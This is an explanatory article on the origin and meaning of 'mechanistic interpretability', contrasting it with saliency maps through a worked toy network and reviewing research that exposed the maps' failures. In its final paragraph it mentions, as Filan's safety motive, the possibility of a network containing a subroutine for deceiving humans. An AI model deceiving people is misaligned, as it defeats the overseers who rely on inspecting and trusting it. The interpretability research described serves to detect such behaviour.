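# The term "mechanistic interpretability": its origin, its contrast with saliency maps, and its changing meaning

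## Neural networks, saliency maps and the competing meanings in brief

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains artificial neural networks by what happens inside them. It is part of interpretability, the wider effort to make such networks understandable to people. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, introduced the phrase to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which are pictures or lists of scores showing how much each part of an input matters for a network's output. Other researchers have since broadened the phrase in several ways, so in a paper today it may describe the method or only indicate which research community its authors belong to.

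The contrast that Olah wanted to draw is easiest to see on a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A network with one hidden unit

A neural network consists of simple units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the results and passes something on. Take a network with two inputs, one unit in the middle and one output:

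$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 - 3x_2 - 1), \qquad y = 2h$$

The multipliers 1, −3 and 2 are weights, which a network learns in training. The network also learns the constant −1, the unit's bias, which is counted as a weight here. The operation max(0, ·) makes *h* a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

If $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 1$, the sum is 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, so *h* is 2 and the output *y* is 4. If $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the sum is −1, so *h* and *y* are both 0. The weights are the same in both cases, but the activations differ. Activations are the values that a network's units take while it processes a particular input.

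Every layer between the input layer and the output layer is a hidden layer, and real networks have many. In an image classifier, the input layer holds the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and the output layer gives a probability for each class of object. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah and several collaborators, describes a hidden layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet as a three-dimensional block of activations. Two dimensions give the position in the image, and the third corresponds to the detectors that the network applies at every position. Some of these detectors respond to things a person would recognise. Several detect floppy ears, and they differ in how droopy the ear is and in what surrounds it.

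A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in activation space, responds to. The unit *h* above has a simple one: the first input exceeds three times the second by more than 1. Directions come in because single units are often untidy. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article by Olah and colleagues, shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. If each unit's activation is one coordinate of a space, any combination of units is a direction in that space, and a direction may track one thing where a unit tracks several. When the article added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, the picture it generated for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic. (Papers on saliency maps often use "feature" for a single input, such as a pixel. That is a different thing.)

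### What saliency scores report

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score that a network gives to a class. They began with a model in which the answer is obvious. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels. The saliency of the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is the size of its derivative:

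$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I = I_0}$$

For a colour image they took the largest of the pixel's three values. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map.

In the small network, the unit is active at the input (6, 1), so the ReLU passes changes straight through. The derivative of *y* with respect to $x_1$ is 2 × 1 = 2, and with respect to $x_2$ it is 2 × (−3) = −6. The saliency scores are the absolute values, 2 and 6, so the second input is rated three times as important as the first. This means only that a tiny change to $x_2$ moves the output three times as far as the same change to $x_1$. The scores don't show that raising $x_2$ lowers the output. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left this kind of saliency map out of their comparison of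 methods because the absolute value conceals evidence against a class.

Gradient times input keeps the sign and takes account of how large each input is. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The score of input *i* is

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

which gives 6 × 2 = 12 for the first input and 1 × (−6) = −6 for the second. The order has flipped.

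| At the input (6, 1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the output | 2 | −6 |
| Gradient saliency | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 12 | −6 |
| Actual fall in output when the input becomes zero | 4 | −6 |

Both rankings are valid. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with two investments whose combined value in ten years is 1.05 times the amount put into the first plus 10 times the amount put into the second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second, because its multiplier is larger. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final sum and the second for $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the multipliers a local attribution and the contributions a global one. Attribution is the general term for methods that assign shares of an output to inputs or internal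 parts, and saliency maps are attribution to inputs.

The last row of the table shows where the estimate breaks down. For $x_2$ it is exact, because the output rises from 4 to 10 without that input. For $x_1$ it is three times the actual change, because the ReLU stops the output from falling below zero. The two scores also add up to 6 although the output is 4, because they omit the bias, which is doubled to −2 on its way to the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a single ReLU with a bias of −10 to show the problem this causes near the threshold. In the network here, if $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ moves from just below 4 to just above it, the output barely rises above zero, but the score of $x_1$ jumps from 0 to about 8.

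The methods fail in a different way when a unit does not fire. At the input (3, 1) both derivatives are zero, so both methods give both inputs a score of zero. Yet the output is zero because of $x_2$; without it, the output would be 4. *Not Just A Black Box* criticizes gradient methods in general for this, arguing that a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information.

Better attribution methods fix some of this. Integrated gradients, one of the methods Ancona and colleagues compare, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline, often all zeros, to the actual input. On the line from (0, 0) to (6, 1), the unit is active for the last two thirds, so the scores are 8 and −4, which add up to exactly 4. But the result is still one number per input. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare can correctly predict the effect of removing each possible group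 of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. Their intuition is that single numbers hold too little information to describe how inputs interact.

Removing the ReLU shows what the gradient scores leave out. The output of this second network is $2x_1 - 6x_2 - 2$. At (6, 1) both networks return 4 and have the same derivatives, so they also have the same saliency and the same gradient times input. At (3, 1), however, the second network returns −2 and the first returns 0. The scores for (6, 1) are therefore not enough to identify which network produced them, but the weights and the layout of the units are. They show that the first network uses a very small algorithm for every input, doubling the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $3x_2 + 1$ and returning zero when there is no excess.

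Saliency maps still hold real information about where objects are in an image. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network trained only on image labels. Their top-5 error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained with object locations. It is harder to tell whether a given map reflects what the network has learned, and later tests of this turned many researchers against the method.

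### Interpretability around 2018

*Feature Visualization* divided the young field into two main threads. Attribution studies which part of an example is responsible for a network's response. Feature visualisation generates examples to show what a network, or one part of it, responds to. The typical procedure starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to increase a chosen unit's activation, with some extra constraints to keep the result from looking like noise. A feature visualisation can therefore describe a single unit without reference to any particular image, unlike a saliency map, which concerns the whole network's response to one image.

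Attribution to pixels was the more familiar of the two threads. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (March 2018) calls the saliency map the most common interface for attribution and says that much recent work dealt with the input and output layers. It argues that single pixels are a poor unit of explanation because the meaning of each depends so heavily on the others, and it objects that the usual maps show one class at a time and skip the hidden layers. The paper already combined attribution with the study of internals by applying it to hidden layers too, multiplying a unit's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it. For *h* at the input (6, 1), this gives 2 × 2 = 4. One could then ask whether a floppy ear, and not just a brown pixel, had counted towards "labrador retriever".

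Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that before large general-purpose models arrived, "interpretation" and "explanation" most often meant saliency methods, although studies of individual neurons had begun at about the same time. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) restrict the claim to computer vision, where they call gradient-based saliency the dominant method. These are expert judgements rather than counts of papers, but the complaints in the 2018 article fit them well.

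Saphra and Wiegreffe's restriction matters because language researchers were doing something else. Natural language processing (NLP) interpretability is the academic tradition of analysing language models that grew up around the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and the BlackboxNLP workshop, which first met in 2018. These researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods from vision, but more often they looked inside their models, at the geometry of the activations, at single neurons, or at what a probe could recover. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For instance, given the activations for "The cat meows for dinner", a part-of-speech probe should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

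Sparse autoencoders are a newer tool with a related purpose, but they don't need a list of properties chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. They hope each feature will represent one thing, even where a single neuron responds to unrelated things, such as the animal faces and car bodies above.

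### Four uses of one term

By October 2024, when *Mechanistic?* appeared, both new and longtime researchers were asking what made an interpretability study "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe answered that the label had four uses, two based on what a study does and two on who did it.

| Saphra and Wiegreffe's name | What it covers | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms | Causal |
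| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations | Internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | Community, narrowly |
| Broad cultural | Any research on the interpretability of AI, above all of language models | Community, broadly |

In their account, a causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables, the causes, into others, the effects. The narrow technical definition requires such mechanisms at the level of a model's intermediate representations. It therefore excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, as well as mere correlations between activations and properties of the input. One method that meets the requirement is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. For example, the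 small network outputs 0 on (3, 1). Replacing *h* in that run with 2, its value on (6, 1), changes the output to 4.

The same piece of work can be mechanistic in some of the term's four senses and not in others. If researchers from the NLP tradition train a probe for parts of speech and stop there, their study is mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it describes a model's internals, but not in the narrow technical sense because it reports only a correlation. It also fits the broad cultural sense but not the narrow one. A saliency map for an image classifier clearly fits only the broad cultural sense. Whether it also fits the broad technical sense is less clear, because the derivative runs through every layer and so depends on the weights and activations, but the finished map shows only pixels.

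Olah's original goal, to understand how a network's weights map to algorithms, has no entry of its own in this scheme. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the early talk of reverse engineering as implicitly causal and discuss it together with the narrow technical definition. There is a good case for keeping reverse engineering separate from causal analysis. The patching experiment establishes that *h* controls the output, but it does not show that the network subtracts three times one input from the other. Anyone can read that subtraction off the weights without running an experiment. In a large network, a proposed algorithm may well need a causal test before anyone should believe it, so the two kinds of work often occur together, but they aim at different results. In the reverse-engineering sense, mechanistic interpretability aims to find the algorithm, and it usually studies circuits. A circuit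 is a subgraph of a network, made of features and the weights between them, that does an identifiable job.

The two cultural uses, however, belong together as a single community sense, because both classify research by who does it. The narrow use covers the group that grew from Olah's work and from concern about AI safety, while the broad use covers everyone who works on interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe apply the narrow use by asking how a paper's lead authors came into the field, so it can include one paper and exclude another that uses the same method.

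## The evidence that made researchers distrust saliency maps

Researchers have no correct saliency map to check others against. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) notes that producing one would require full knowledge of how a network reaches its decisions, which is what people want the map to show them. Critics therefore tested the maps indirectly, by changing the network or the image in a way that should have had a predictable effect on the map and checking whether it did. Three papers from 2017 and 2018 tried different changes and found different faults. A few months after the last of them, *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) listed the robustness of saliency maps as a myth, but still called importance scores of this kind the most popular form of interpretation.

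### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) started from the basic requirement that a saliency map should change when the network's weights change. The weights hold what the network has learned, so a map that doesn't change with them can't help someone find faults in the network.

To test this, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, with random numbers. They worked from the output down to the input in 17 steps, recomputing the map of the same image after each step. In another version they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images.

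They compared the maps from before and after using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. One used the signed scores and the other used their absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOGs), which summarise the directions of the edges in each map.

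The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps showed no change however much of the network was random. GradCAM weights each activation map in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, and it makes cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. Guided GradCAM multiplies GradCAM's map by Guided Backprop's.

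Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the map of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomized. The maps also still resembled the originals according to SSIM, the HOG measure and the rank correlation of absolute values. However, the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

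Multiplying by the input explains most of this. If a pixel's value is zero, gradient times input gives it a score of zero whatever the weights are. The background of an MNIST digit is all zeros, so the digit's shape remains visible however the weights are randomised. The weights only determine the signs and sizes of the scores inside that shape.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test in which they randomised the training labels instead of the network's weights. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, although it did no better than chance on new images. Then they compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses gave the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations could not depend on the link between a scan and its diagnosis. The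 maps of the gradient, of GradCAM and of SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, all changed. Guided Backprop still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit in the image. Gradient times input and integrated gradients changed sign in places but kept the digit's shape, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst might well mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

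"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no neural network. The output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants. The paper traced the resemblance to the architecture by analysing a network with a single convolutional layer, in which one small filter slides over the whole image. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. Within a uniform region the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the network has learned nothing. A person who expects a bird classifier to rely on the bird will then find the bird's outline convincing as an explanation.

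These results count against particular methods and, more broadly, against judging maps by eye. But the plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues had used in 2013, passed both tests, so the results do not discredit every saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues hoped readers would take the paper as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Replies to the randomisation tests

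Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected to the use of absolute values. They showed that integrated gradients passes the test when the scores keep their signs, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues published agree with this. Researchers still disagree about whether to judge the method by its numbers or by the picture a user sees.

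Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task had confounded the experiment. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map may well highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps then look alike even if the method depends entirely on the weights. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem to a lesser degree, because many show one centred object.

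So they designed tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should produce different maps. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the cut digits from the whole ones. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. After training, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop maps both covered the espresso and left out the baboon. The maps of networks without this training covered both photographs.

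This is good evidence that Guided Backprop does depend on the weights for some tasks, and one such task is enough to refute the claim that it never does. But Yona and Greenfeld support it with example maps rather than similarity scores, and the finding is of little use to someone with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, for which Guided Backprop gave the same map with and without learned weights. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but worry that a carefully controlled version of the test may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

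Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between the randomisation test and a test that covers parts of the image. In the second test, they covered the 30 regions that a map rated most important with patches from a blurred copy of the image, then measured how far the network's output fell. The better a map finds the regions the network relies on, the steeper the fall should be. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backprop, which had failed the randomisation test outright, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the contributing units at each layer.

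One reason they give is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method produced pure random noise, the covariance would be about zero, the similarity would be close to its minimum, and this useless method would get top marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to that.

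Their other reason is that randomising the network from the top leaves its lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of random weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as another group of the same size, and random weights happen to give the strong group a positive total. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weak group then matches or exceeds that total only about 3 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may hardly affect the output.

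This second argument is weaker once the randomisation reaches the bottom layer, because no learned detectors remain, and Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same even then. Binder and colleagues do not dispute this, and they recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also concede that their own occlusion test has a weakness, since a partly blurred photograph is an unnatural input and covering regions differently would give different results.

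### Small changes to the image

Guided Backprop's maps changed too little. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found maps that changed too much. They looked for a perturbation δ of an image *x* that would alter the map *I* as far as possible while the image looked the same and the predicted label stayed put:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and an unchanged label}$$

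*D* measures the difference between two maps, and ε is the most that any one pixel value may change. The search took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that increased *D*. One version of the attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third shifted importance towards a region chosen in advance. The researchers tested the attacks on 512 images that an ImageNet classifier had labelled correctly, using maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input.

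All three methods proved vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the least so. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck both before and after an imperceptible change to the image, but after the change the maps highlighted a cloud above the truck.

Even random changes to an image, with no adversary choosing them, could disturb the fine detail of its saliency map. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 units, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps mostly stayed the same, so ordinary noise is less of a problem for someone who uses a map to see roughly which object mattered than for someone who reads off single pixels.

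This problem comes from the bends in a network's function, such as the threshold of the one-unit network $y = 2\max(0,\; x_1 - 3x_2 - 1)$, where the gradient jumps although the output barely changes. A large network has many such bends and many inputs, so a tiny change to each input can add up to a large change in the gradient. A linear model does not have this problem because its gradient is the same for every input.

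The best defence of gradient maps comes from Ghorbani and colleagues themselves. They argue that a map correctly shows how sensitive the network is at one exact point, both before and after the attack, and that the network's own behaviour is fragile. But a correct calculation is little help to a doctor who, in their example, uses the map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. Their argument also suggests changing the network rather than the map's formula. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), part of a line of work that takes this approach, combines adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed images, with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps.

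### A constant that the network cancels

Kindermans and colleagues changed the network and its inputs together, so that nothing of substance changed at all. They added a constant vector *m* to every input and adjusted the bias of each unit in the first layer to cancel it:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b - w^{\top} m$$

Here *w* is the list of the unit's input weights. Each unit then receives the same sum as before, so every activation and prediction stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation should stay the same too, and call this requirement input invariance.

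We can see what can go wrong by lowering both inputs of the one-unit network by 1, so that *m* = (−1, −1). With weights 1 and −3, $w^{\top}m$ is −1 + 3 = 2, and the bias goes from −1 to −3. The input (6, 1) becomes (5, 0), and the unit computes 5 − 0 − 3 = 2, as before.

| | Original network at (6, 1) | Shifted network at (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 2, −6 | 2, −6 |
| Gradient times input | 12, −6 | 10, 0 |
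| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) in both | 8, −4 | 4, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the data | 8, −4 | 8, −4 |

The gradient is unchanged, but the second input's score under gradient times input goes from negative to zero. The same happens with integrated gradients if the baseline is zero in both networks. On the line from (0, 0) to (5, 0), the unit is active for only the last 40 per cent, so the first input scores 5 × 2 × 0.4 = 4. The second input stays at 0 along the line, so it scores 0. If the baseline shifts with the data, to (−1, −1), integrated gradients gives the original scores again.

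Other shifts distort the attributions more. With *m* = (−6, −2), the bias happens to stay at −1 and the input becomes (0, −1). The output is still 4, but gradient times input now gives 0 to the first input and +6 to the second, so the second input gets all the credit even though it had counted against the output before the shift.

Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks on MNIST, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3 per cent accurate. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zeros but identical maps with a black image as the baseline, because black is the lowest pixel value in either coding and so shifts with the data. When they added a checkerboard pattern to the inputs instead of a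 single number, the black baseline no longer helped, and the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they had tried. They also built a shift from a hand-drawn cat to show that someone could plan a misleading map in advance.

One defence is that the two maps differ because they compare the input with different baselines. A baseline of zeros is a black image in the coding from 0 to 1 and a white image in the coding from −1 to 0, so the maps should not be expected to agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) generalises this defence. It traces many failures of attribution to choices that papers left unstated, such as the baseline, and recommends reporting those choices.

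That reply is fair for integrated gradients, whose baseline is an explicit setting. It works less well for gradient times input, where the comparison with zero is built in and easy to overlook. Reporting a baseline also doesn't help anyone choose one. Kindermans and colleagues observe that a poor baseline is harder to spot for sound or text than for images, where people can at least look at the map and notice something odd.

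Guided Backprop passed this test but failed the weight randomisation test, so a method's reputation depends a good deal on which test a reader has in mind.

### The impossibility theorems

The experiments did not settle whether a better attribution method could avoid all these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of methods cannot, at least for questions that people often want them to answer. Examples include whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the predicted chance of a loan, and whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark.

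The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the baseline. A linear method, here, treats each input separately when the network is a sum of separate functions of its inputs. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Advocates have often presented both properties as virtues.

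A network with a single input is enough to see the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and compare two functions:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,x, \qquad g(x) = 3\max(0, x) - 5\max(0, x-2)$$

Both *f* and *g* are 0 at the baseline and 4 at *x* = 3, so every complete method must give the input a score of 4 in both cases. But at *x* = 3, *f* is rising, while *g* has passed its peak at *x* = 2 and is falling with a slope of −2. Someone who sees only the score can't know whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. At *x* = 5, *g* is back to 0, so its score is also 0, although *g* is still falling.

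Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any behaviour a user might want to distinguish near a given input, provided that the class of models is rich enough to include fairly simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary ReLU networks are. They treat the user as someone running a statistical test. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, its specificity is the probability of raising no false alarm, and both refer to the least favourable model. For any rule that looks only at the scores of a complete and linear method,

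$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on each, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat it.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient. In the example, the gradient is 4/3 for *f* and −2 for *g*, so it distinguishes how the two functions respond to small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use the gradient to determine whether a network is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input. The more elaborate methods can fail even for small changes, because their scores also depend on how the network behaves near the baseline, far from the input.

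Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem describes a worst case, and that training might still favour functions for which the scores are informative. They offer two kinds of evidence against relying on this. For a simple family of polynomials with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the scores with what happened when they varied an input. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near an input, sometimes did much better, but on images every method was near chance.

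The image results call for some caution, because the questions concerned single pixels and people mostly read saliency maps for regions. Still, the theorem undermines some inferences that researchers have drawn. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values (the quantity that SHAP estimates) that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, but even a value of zero does not imply that.

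They suggest choosing an exact question and then running the network many times to answer it. Assuming the network's output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but it answers the user's question.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved a related result. If equally good models rely to different degrees on strongly correlated inputs, no ranking of those inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof takes four lines, and the preprint includes a computer-checked version.

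### Saliency maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use saliency maps, but the criticism changed what they publish alongside them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists both weight randomisation and input shifts among its metrics, and papers on new methods now routinely include the randomisation test. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that searches for a mask of sufficient pixels. It reports that the areas selected before and after randomising a whole network overlapped by only about 4 per cent, on average over 100 ImageNet images. By the argument of Binder and colleagues, this result makes it likely that the masks depend on the weights, but it does not measure how good the masks are.

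Whether a method passes can also depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with built-in explanation maps. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the overlap between the top tenth of the regions was 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass. The paper attributes the apparent failure to the cosine measure, which is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a new variant of LRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers had lost their weights. Given the known objections to the test, the paper uses it as one diagnostic among several, so even a result like this no longer disqualifies a method.

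Medical researchers also still use saliency scores. *LAYER* (2025) ranks layers of tissue by their importance for predicting a form of low back pain. To check the scores, it gave the network random weights and found that their average size dropped significantly. This test is weaker than that of Adebayo and colleagues, because a random network could produce the same map with smaller scores.

*Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution methods favour whatever stands out visually, whether or not it helps with the task. This is a particular concern in medicine, because brain lesions often stand out in MRI scans, as cancerous cells do in tissue images. A map may therefore highlight them because they are conspicuous rather than because they are useful. Yona and Greenfeld had argued that convenient images could make a sound method look insensitive to the network, and *Feature salience* adds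 that such images can also make an unsound method look accurate. It calls for earlier success stories to be re-examined.

Researchers still defend saliency maps for mostly modest uses. The gradient describes how a network responds to very small changes in its input, and a map that does well in occlusion tests can point to the regions that a prediction needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, recommends attribution for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but not on its own for explaining the computation inside the network.

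## How the phrase came into use, 2018 to 2021

Chris Olah was working at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, when criticism of saliency maps began to appear. In 2024 he wrote two short social media posts about how he came to use the term "mechanistic interpretability", and Saphra and Wiegreffe quote both posts in their reference list. In both, he gives his colleagues' distrust of saliency maps as the reason. But he was writing about six years after the events, when researchers were already arguing about what the term meant. Texts from 2018 to 2021 support much of his account, although they contain little about saliency maps.

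### Olah's account

In the first post, Olah wrote that he had introduced the term to distinguish his work on circuits from much of the other work going on "circa 2018", notably saliency maps. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of such methods. When he later started the interpretability team at OpenAI, he used the term for the team's goal, to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms".

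The second post describes what prompted him. Shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him matter-of-factly on a walk that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject. Olah wanted such people to realise that his work was quite different, and to give the subject a second look.

The name was therefore partly a response to interpretability's bad reputation. Someone who had concluded from saliency maps that interpretability was worthless had no reason to read another paper on it, but a new adjective might persuade them to. The distinction between mechanistic interpretability and saliency maps is also a real one, since two networks can have the same saliency scores for an input and still compute different functions.

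No record from the time confirms the walk, but the mood Olah describes is plausible. Been Kim, who worked at Google Brain, co-wrote the papers on weight randomisation tests and on constant shifts to the input. In both, she and her co-authors criticised particular methods and not interpretability as a whole, so they did not go as far as Olah's colleague.

Saphra and Wiegreffe derive the adjective "mechanistic" from causal mechanisms, but in the passages they quote from Olah's two posts, he does not mention causality, and in the first he refers to algorithms. NLP researchers already occasionally used "mechanisms" for the way a network implements an algorithm internally. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis as an example and trace the usage to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who in the 1970s distinguished several levels at which one can analyse an information-processing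 system.

### Filan's "mechanistic transparency"

A very similar label, "mechanistic transparency", appeared almost two years before the first article on circuits. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley used it in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), a notice dated 10 June that announced a blog post by one of its researchers.

Filan wanted tools that would turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal description of an algorithm that a programmer can read. Developers would read it to learn what the network does without running it. The pseudocode could contain large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats" if each could be broken down into smaller steps of the same kind. The breakdown would end in pieces of the network small enough for a person to understand with pen and paper within an hour. The one-unit network in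 the earlier example is already that small, and its pseudocode would fit on one line.

The pseudocode had to be faithful. If someone kept replacing each large step with its own pseudocode until no large steps remained, the result should be the original network or one so close to it that the differences don't matter. If the result was only close, Filan thought developers should deploy it instead of the original to be safe, since it was the network they had explained exactly.

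Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, as Filan showed with an image classifier of 256 layers. Let $f_1$ stand for the first 128 layers and $f_2$ for the rest. Then

$$\text{output} = f_2(f_1(\text{input}))$$

describes the network perfectly and explains nothing. So Filan also required steps that people can understand. A good description of the classifier would show how it uses edge detectors to find floppy ears, spheres and textures, and how it combines these into a judgement about the image.

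Filan did not compare his requirements with saliency maps, but a saliency map would not meet them, because it concerns one input and describes no steps. He was motivated by AI safety, since developers might find, for example, a subroutine for deceiving humans before they let a system act in the world. He also considered parts of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah had co-written, relevant to his plan, including its use of matrix factorisation to group neurons. He saw this as a step towards finding the larger units of an algorithm.

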